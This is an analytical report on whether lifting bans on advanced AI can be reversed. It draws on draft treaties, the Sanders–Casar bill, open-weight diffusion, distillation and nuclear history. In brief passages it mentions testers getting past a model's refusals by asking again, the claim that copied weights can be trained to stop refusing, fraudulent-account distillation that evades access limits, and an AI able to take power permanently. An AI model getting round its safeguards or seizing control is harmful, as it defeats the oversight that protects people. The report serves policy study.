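# The irreversibility of lifting a technology ban

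## What it means to lift a ban, and why lifting may be final

A technology ban is an enforced prohibition on developing, holding or using a technology, or on doing so above a stated limit. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids an entire class of weapons. Since 2025, researchers and legislators have drafted bans on the most capable forms of artificial intelligence. Most of them expect at least part of what they forbid to become legal again some day.

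A government that keeps a ban can still lift it later, with only a delay, but one that lifts a ban may be unable to reimpose it effectively. By then, people may have learned how to make the technology, bought the equipment, copied the files and built businesses around it. Legislators can restore the old wording of the law, but that would not by itself undo these changes.

In this report, a *relaxation* is any step that permits what the ban forbade, from a single licence for one laboratory to full repeal. A *re-ban* is an attempt to restore the prohibition afterwards. *Diffusion* is the spread of designs, files, equipment and know-how to people who did not have them. A relaxation is *recallable* if a re-ban could still undo its effects for practical purposes, even though people would remember what they had learned. A relaxation that has put a forbidden method on ten thousand strangers' laptops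 is not recallable, but one that has let three laboratories use the method under inspection is, if the inspectors can seal the equipment and keep track of the staff.

### Harm, knowledge and the ability to act

People who call the lifting of a ban irreversible can mean different things. Some mean that it can lead to harm, such as deaths, that nobody can undo even if the law later changes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, rest their case mainly on harm of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons or mass surveillance. In their view, an AI system capable of permanently taking power from humans would be a worse kind of harm,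 because nobody could then correct the mistake.

Others call lifting a ban irreversible because the knowledge it releases cannot be taken back. Published methods and copied files stay in circulation, whether or not they have harmed anyone yet.

The political ability to act can also disappear. A ban needs people who want it, officials who enforce it and, for a technology that crosses borders, other states that go along. Relaxing the ban can weaken all of this support. Firms that have invested in a newly legal product lobby to keep it, customers come to rely on it, and a state that suspects its rival of exploiting the relaxation has a reason to refuse a new ban. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 the United States and China were not worried enough to agree on a halt even once. Even if a government does find the will to impose a ban, it cannot count on finding it again after lifting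 the ban.

Whether lifting a ban can be reversed is a separate question from whether the harm it causes is permanent. Suppose a company runs a newly permitted AI system on its own computers, never releases the underlying file, and the system helps a customer cause a disaster. The harm is permanent, but the government could still shut the service down that evening, so lifting the ban was reversible. Now suppose the company publishes the file and nothing bad happens for five years. Lifting the ban probably became irreversible within the first week. This second case is more dangerous for policy, because five years without an accident look like evidence that lifting the ban went well, and if the evidence then changes, the government can no longer recall the file.

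### Weights, compute thresholds and hosted access

AI is hard to ban again once a ban is lifted because a trained model is a file that can be copied. The file contains the model's *weights*, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automatic training process, not an engineer, sets these numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them, and training the most advanced models occupies thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

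A developer who posts the file for anyone to download has released an *open-weight* model. A developer who offers *hosted access* keeps the file on its own computers and lets customers send requests over a network. Customers may get much the same use out of either arrangement, but a host can later refuse a request, drop a customer or switch the service off, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no such control over copies already downloaded.

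Drafters of AI bans have trouble describing a dangerous model file in advance, so they often limit the computation used to make one. A *compute threshold* is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Such limits are appealing because the chips used for training are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding and counting them.

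A threshold of this kind, however, limits the training of a model and hardly affects the copying or running of a finished one. Scher and colleagues write that once somebody has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control running as well as training, which calls for more invasive measures. A new ban would therefore often have to be harsher than the original, and the public would have to accept it after a period without one.

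### How current proposals treat lifting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition would stand until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions concern opinion before the ban is lifted. The statement names nobody to measure the scientific consensus and has no provision for a consensus that turns out to be wrong. These omissions leave most of the problem unaddressed, though they may be justified in a text short enough for so many people to sign.

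The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is far more detailed. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly four and five times that much compute to train. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather chips with more combined capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

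One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the standard precision, so sixteen, the most an unmonitored cluster can have, perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At full speed, they would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week and the upper threshold of 10^24 in two years. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need two weeks and four years. The cluster's owner could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but would have to be very patient to reach the upper one.

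That protection weakens if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would fall below the level that anyone monitors. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as large training runs. If a government allowed research again but kept every limit on training, two years of progress at the historical rate would make methods nine times as efficient. A government that then restored the research ban would have to cut its thresholds ninefold to regain the protection it had before.

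Scher and colleagues say less about how the agreement would end, and they note that the details remain open to debate. Restrictions might end once alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of solving its problems and its experts agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. These last conditions would have to outlive the ban, so the draft envisages something closer to a licence for one closely watched project than to repeal. Its drafters also concede that leaders might lift the ban because they feared a covert project was about to succeed, after weighing that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In that case, they would be lifting the ban without evidence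 of safety.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fuller legal text on the companion website to a 2025 book from the same institute, includes rules for smaller relaxations. A fifteen-member Executive Council could, by a two-thirds vote, authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Changing the thresholds themselves seems to need only a simple majority. If that rule covers raising the limits as well as lowering them, the Council could loosen the ban for everybody more easily than it could license one hospital's training run, which is backwards if large relaxations are the hard ones to reverse. The drafters stress that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. They plainly had tightening in mind, since their emergency procedure lets the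 agency's head change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, where inaction would pose a security risk.

The proposal that has come closest to becoming law takes another approach to lifting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It combines a ban on superintelligence, which the sponsors call permanent, with a pause on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives no condition for ending the ban. In American law, a permanent statute is one without an expiry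 date, and a later Congress can repeal it like any other. Congress could therefore lift the ban at any time, and the summary contains no safety test that a repeal would have to pass.

Even the pause would end once a department had hired its staff and published its rules, which could happen without anyone having learned whether advanced AI is safe. After that, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could withdraw its approval of a hosted service a month later, but approving a public download would be its last effective decision about that model.

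In March 2026, Sanders had proposed another way to end a ban, in a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The clause guards against lifting the moratorium by accident or by implication, but lets whichever Congress votes on it set the standard of evidence.

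The September bill has lost some support among people who favour restraint because its ban would be permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepted that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for some years, until ideas about regulation and alignment had improved, but opposed a permanent and unilateral ban. The bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

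The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this overreaches, because the sponsors themselves attribute that capacity to models already in use. This also means that a first ban on AI, enacted now, would face part of the difficulty of a re-ban, since it would have to cover systems that people already have.

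### A ban with an AI system as its enforcer

These proposals rely on human institutions to detect and stop violations. An older idea is to give the task to a machine. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a system moderately more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and charged with holding back more advanced AI and other dangerous technologies until people understood them better. The system would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by human-level AI could probably pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Combining the two ideas without Goertzel's 200-year limit would produce a ban that no election or change of mood could weaken.

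A system able to enforce a ban worldwide might well count as superintelligence under both the MIRI draft and the Sanders–Casar bill, so its builders would need an exemption from the ban itself. To lift the ban, someone would need the authority to tell the system to stop enforcing it. Reimposing the ban would not require the new coalition that a treaty would need, provided that the system was still running, still followed instructions and could still overpower whatever had been developed since the ban was relaxed.

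The power to lift a ban may belong to a legislature, a council of states or the people who instruct such a machine. Before using it, they need to settle whether they can lift the ban in reversible stages, so that problems come to light while reinstating the ban would still work. They also need to decide how much more evidence of safety to require before any step that would be final.

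## How capability spreads once a ban is lifted

A government that wants to restore a ban has to deal with the capabilities people acquired while it was lifted. Once a government permits an AI model, people can copy its weights, read about the methods behind it, train another model on its outputs, buy machines to run it, or hire someone who helped to build it. Copied weights are usable immediately and don't wear out, whereas an engineer can do little without chips and colleagues and eventually retires. A renewed ban is therefore far more likely to work against some of these channels than others.

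### Copied weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model, with every ability that worried the people who wrote the ban. Copying is easy even for very large models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. It was then by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes a little over six hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

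Running the copy takes more equipment than storing it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would fill thirty-five of them, or eighteen if the owner compressed each parameter to half a byte, a common method that loses some accuracy. The MIRI draft would let people keep sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. That limit would narrowly exclude K3, but DeepSeek V4, at a little over half the size, would need only about ten with the same compression. An owner could still run K3 within the limit, though slowly, by keeping part of the weights in ordinary computer memory.

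Using an open model is also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes tests in which models attacked a simulated company network. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's built-in safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Anyone who has a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing altogether.

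Copies also spread in modified form. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An enforcer searching for exact copies of the original files would miss most of these.

Weights can spread without their developer deciding to publish them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Licensing weights to a few hundred trustworthy laboratories would carry the same risk. Theft can be worse than a leak for an enforcer, because nobody looks for the copy if the thief keeps quiet. It also gives the thief the leading developer's model immediately, while users of open models have to wait for an open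 developer to catch up.

A model file does not decay, though some of its uses may. For example, software companies patch the flaws that a hacking model exploits, but the model can also use those patches to develop new attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The attacks worked on six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A new ban could also make a leaked model more valuable. Leaked models normally fall behind as better ones appear, but if the ban stops everyone from training better ones, the leaked model stays among the best in the world.

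### Published methods

A paper that explains how to build a model can be copied for free, but the reader still has to build it. How long that takes depends on the method. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories produced their own within months. Some used several times less computation. Epoch speculatively estimates that o1 took about ten times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-R1.

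Ho suggests that capability spreads quickly partly because people learn that a thing is possible, as when other runners matched the first four-minute mile. Everybody learns this on the day of a successful demonstration, even if the developer publishes nothing else, and a new ban cannot undo it.

Someone who reads about a method in a paper still needs chips, data and a lot of trial and error to use it. Ho points out that even a company that understood a rival's method at once would have to launch a new training run, which might take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what works from other people's papers. Published methods remain usable, although better ones replace them. A restored research ban could stop further improvements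 but could not withdraw those already published.

### Distillation from hosted models

A customer of a hosted model gets only its answers, but can use them to train another model. To distil a stronger model, a developer writes or generates many thousands of prompts in the area of interest, sends them to that model, and stores the replies, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains their own model to produce similar text, and can also use the stronger model to grade their model's attempts.

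Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, and a small student model keeps less of them than a large one. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, according to Epoch AI. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse in general use than on the tests their makers targeted.

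Developers have gone to great lengths to collect text generated by rivals' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, as Just Security reported.

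According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. The 151 million exchanges are about nine times the February total for three laboratories.

Closing accounts slows the extraction without ending it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case, in which the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. If a government shut down the hosted model, it would produce no new answers to train on, but the student models would keep the capabilities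 they had already gained.

Sources disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI take the strongest position, calling distillation the core of development at six Chinese companies. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* likewise calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, drawing on Chinese technical papers from 2024 to 2026.

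The agencies write in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But some of the models they list came out after that period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, while R1 had already appeared in January. DeepSeek may well have distilled all of these models for later work, but the advisory cannot be right about both the models and the period.

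On the other side, Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that training on a stronger model's text gives a useful head start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting off access would slow that progress much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, compares individual companies in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, and judged the use by Moonshot and MiniMax to be much broader. In a later post as natolambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert also disputed that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Lambert argued that this would cost too much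 and help too little.

Many of the participants have something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the episode to argue for chip export limits it already supported. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai suggest that Washington has made distillation a priority to align its own agencies and legislators.

Ho's estimate for Epoch AI lies between the two camps. Ho thinks distillation probably reduces the computation a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold, and sometimes reduces it much more for a narrow skill. Ho calls the evidence patchy. A fourfold saving would be enough to bring a model that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train unaided down to 10^24, the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

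It is also unclear whether a distilled model can match the model it was trained to imitate. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission do not replicate the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills. Enforcers would be unwise to count on distilled models staying weaker, since developers can train them further by other means.

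### Equipment already sold

Chips spread much more slowly than files, because each one costs as much to make as the last. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Chips have to be shipped, use a lot of electricity, and need cooling and spare parts. They are useful only with a model to run or a method to train one. Chips fail, and newer ones outperform them, so a country that can no longer buy replacements loses capacity year by year. Governments have therefore focused on restricting chip exports, though Epoch AI notes that a developer can smuggle chips or rent them over the internet.

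None of this helps much with the equipment in people's homes. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared leading models with open-weight models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best performance from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on a combined index of several tests, one point more than o1 had just under eight months earlier.

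This is still the latest figure for consumer hardware on Epoch AI's list, and it predates a year of rapid change. Epoch also warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The losses in small distilled models also suggest a longer lag. But a ban reimposed after such a model was already on the internet would have to reach gaming computers, which no current proposal would have inspectors check.

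### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between closed and open models is the nearest thing to a measurement of how fast capability spreads. It is the time it takes before anyone can download a model about as capable as one its owner keeps private. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months, or 8 points on the index.

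The scores are less exact than these averages suggest. In April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out in the same week. Kimi scored 151.6 (confidence interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (155.4 to 165.8). The intervals overlap, but the gap has been in the same direction across many models, so there is little doubt that it exists.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using a different measure from Epoch's. It compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models and so has a reason to favor a low estimate, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

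In hacking skills, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February. The testers also ran each model ten times on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about twenty machines. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

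The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI tested only two open models in this round. AISI did not try especially hard to maximize the models' performance, so its results may slightly understate what they can do. It also cautions against projecting the result forward, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that open developers had not yet matched. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

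By October, the leading open model was GLM-5.3. Barry reports in the Epoch AI analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its cyber score matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the results do not establish that the gap has widened again.

The most recent figures also show how much open models' lag behind closed ones depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open model on a general index. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until a stronger open model reduces it. The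 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

All of these figures come from a period of open competition, and the lag after a ban could be quite different. Today's followers have chips, staff, data and training runs under way, and they can study the leaders' papers and pay for outputs from the leaders' models. After a long and well-enforced ban, few followers would have any of these advantages. If the first relaxation licensed only one project and barred outsiders from querying its model, rivals could easily need years to catch up.

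The measured lag also depends on whether developers choose to publish their models. Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and Meta has gone back and forth. A legal penalty for publishing weights would change those decisions, and public models would fall further behind even if the followers' private models were as good as before.

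There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. If factories kept making better chips for other purposes during the ban, many groups could start as soon as it ended. They would already know that the capability is achievable, and they could build on copies of models from before the ban. Raschka also points out that laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release a model. An enforcer who measures the lag from the public release of a licensed model may therefore miss months in which employees could have leaked it or spies could have stolen it.

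A figure of three to seven months is best read as the time well-equipped competitors need to catch up when they are already developing similar systems. It might be about right after a short or poorly enforced ban, but it is probably too short after a strict one, unless somebody steals the weights, in which case there is no lag.

### People, and whether a technology can be uninvented

People take knowledge that never gets into papers with them when they change jobs, often from a leading laboratory to a smaller one, though Epoch AI notes that many move the other way. Hiring them is expensive. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The new employer still needs chips and a team, and the knowledge fades as people retire or the field moves on.

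*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) uses this fading to make the strongest case against treating the spread of a technology as permanent. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from other practitioners, and that documents do not fully convey. The sociologist Harry Collins had found a clear example in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

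MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing nuclear weapons depends on skill of this kind, the weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, because the skill lasts only as long as people practise and teach it. If governments stopped designing and testing weapons, and the last designers retired without training successors, the blueprints would remain, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

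MacKenzie and Spinardi had three main kinds of evidence. First, the planners of the wartime bomb project expected a handful of physicists to solve the design problem, but Los Alamos ended up employing thousands of people. Second, the countries that followed were no faster, even with excellent information. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested its own version in 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, compared with about three for the American project. Third, American designers said in interviews that their computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion. Designers had to learn to judge how far to trust the programs, which took years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test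 results.

When the United States set out to refurbish an ageing warhead in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency eventually made Fogbank again, after years of delay and at considerable expense.

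The comparison of national programmes is weaker evidence than it appears. The Soviet Union and Britain were poorer than the United States and recovering from a war, and both had to build an industry to produce plutonium before they could test a bomb. Building that industry may have taken much of the time and held up bomb design. All five original nuclear powers also succeeded in their first tests, which is evidence against design skill being a severe obstacle.

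An American experiment raises a similar doubt. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, although nobody built it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people would still know a bomb can work, and they never claimed that reinvention would be impossible. The record fits a modest version of their thesis, in which the loss of skill delays a determined state by some years but does not stop it.

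The need for tacit knowledge does little to limit the use of AI models whose weights have been published, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how to train one. It limits nuclear weapons more, because a government that disarms can count and dismantle its existing warheads, and building new ones would require that knowledge. Nobody can count the copies of a published file, so a government could not confirm that all of them had been deleted.

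Training a new frontier model is a closer parallel to bomb design. MiniMax and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments and the salaries at leading laboratories both suggest that much of the necessary knowledge is not in published papers. But the skill seems to spread faster than bomb design did. Several laboratories followed o1 with similar models within months, and far more people now train large models than ever designed warheads. A ban would probably have to last many years, and cover research as well as large training runs, before the skill became scarce.

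Even a brief relaxation of a ban may have lasting effects. Suppose a ban has held for twenty years and most of the people who could train a frontier model have retired. A government then licenses a few laboratories, but changes its mind three years later. It can seal the computers and lock away the weights, but a new generation, in their twenties and thirties, now knows how to do the work. Much of the protection that came from two decades of forgetting is gone, and a new ban would take decades to restore it.

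AI systems may also acquire the skill of training models. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. As a model becomes able to do more of the work of training models, its weights contain more of the engineers' tacit knowledge, in a form that anyone can copy. Even if a ban outlasted every engineer who had trained a frontier model, a single surviving copy of the weights would still give its owner much of what those engineers knew.

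## What happened when governments tried to restore controls

If published files cannot be recalled but equipment can, the difference should be visible in the history of earlier technologies. Governments have tried to restore controls over uranium enrichment, encryption, home-made guns, dangerous viruses and AI chips. Some of these controls came too late to have much effect, while others worked better than their critics had expected.

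### The American rule on making information secret again

The US government has written rules for restoring one kind of control, the secrecy of information it has already released. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which was still in force in 2025, governs most classified material. Under section 1.7, an agency may reclassify a document that it has declassified and properly released only if the information can be "reasonably recovered without bringing undue attention" to it. The head of the agency must also personally approve each reclassification in writing, after determining that it would prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security.

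Under the regulations that carry out the order, information counts as recoverable only if the agency knows who most of the holders are and can contact them. If the information went online, officials must also consider how many times people opened it and whether anyone copied, cited or publicised it. A memo that three historians photocopied in a reading room might pass this test, but a file that strangers had been downloading for a week would almost certainly fail.

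Presidents have disagreed about whether to allow reclassification. Reagan's 1982 order permitted it for recoverable information, Clinton's 1995 order forbade it, and Bush's 2003 order permitted it again. Around the same time, agencies were removing old records from the open shelves of the National Archives. In 2006 the government's secrecy auditors counted more than 25,000 withdrawn records and concluded that about a quarter of those they sampled should clearly have stayed on the shelves. The historian Matthew Aid, who exposed the programme, already had copies of some of the records, and the State Department had printed others in its official histories, so withdrawing these mainly showed readers which pages worried the agencies.

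The order also gives the government no power over work that foreigners do abroad, which was a large part of the difficulty with gas centrifuges.

### Gas centrifuges

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which a bomb needs in concentrated form. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant passes the gas through a long chain of these machines, called a cascade, until it is rich enough for a reactor or a bomb.

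The American wartime bomb project gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because its machines kept breaking down. The Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe and other prisoners of the Soviet Union solved the mechanical problems after the war. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, the main changes were a needle-point bearing, loose damping that let the rotor settle on its own axis, and an electromagnetic drive. None required a special material. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and went around Europe and the United States showing people how to build the machine. In 1958 and 1959 he worked at the University of Virginia, which wrote up the results in unclassified reports with diagrams and photographs.

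*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified documents to show that American officials became alarmed about the gas centrifuge in early 1960. Union Carbide, a government contractor, estimated that an industrial country could be producing bomb-grade uranium in about five years, and a country with little industry in about eight, if it had help. A small centrifuge plant would use about four megawatts of power. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed hundreds or perhaps thousands, so a centrifuge plant would be much easier to hide.

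The United States asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to keep centrifuge research secret, and by early 1961 all four countries had informally agreed to do so. Too much was already in print to make the whole subject secret, so they concentrated on protecting further developments, including the design of cascades and of new machines, among them any whose rotor walls moved at 400 metres a second or more. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, told the Americans that German researchers had published widely on gas flow and even on cascades, but had not released their practical know-how, which might be the key. British officials thought that somebody could probably make bomb material using the open literature, though not economically.

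The negotiations made the technology better known. Somebody leaked them to a trade publication that summer, and on October 11, 1960, the New York Times and the Washington Post ran front-page stories about a device that might spread nuclear weapons. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

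The agreement did keep the best designs within a small group. By the end of 1966, about 500 or 600 Americans (Burr gives both figures) had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. The secrecy held until the mid-1970s, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran with equipment and drawings.

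Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build the older, simpler centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported from the same research that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dated the change to the 1970s and 1980s. Tools that had been state of the art in the 1950s were by then commonplace, and a state mainly needed to know how to run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked that ability.

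*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade in centrifuge parts, makes nearly the opposite case. According to the presentation, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and bought what they needed abroad, so there were purchases for export controls to stop. The two accounts can be reconciled because Kemp's claim is about what a state could do if it chose the simple design and worked patiently, whereas these four governments relied on foreign suppliers. Kemp has argued that Iran would have done better with the simple machine than with the one it got from Khan. If so, equipment controls were useful partly because the buyers chose poorly, and a better-advised government might not make the same choice.

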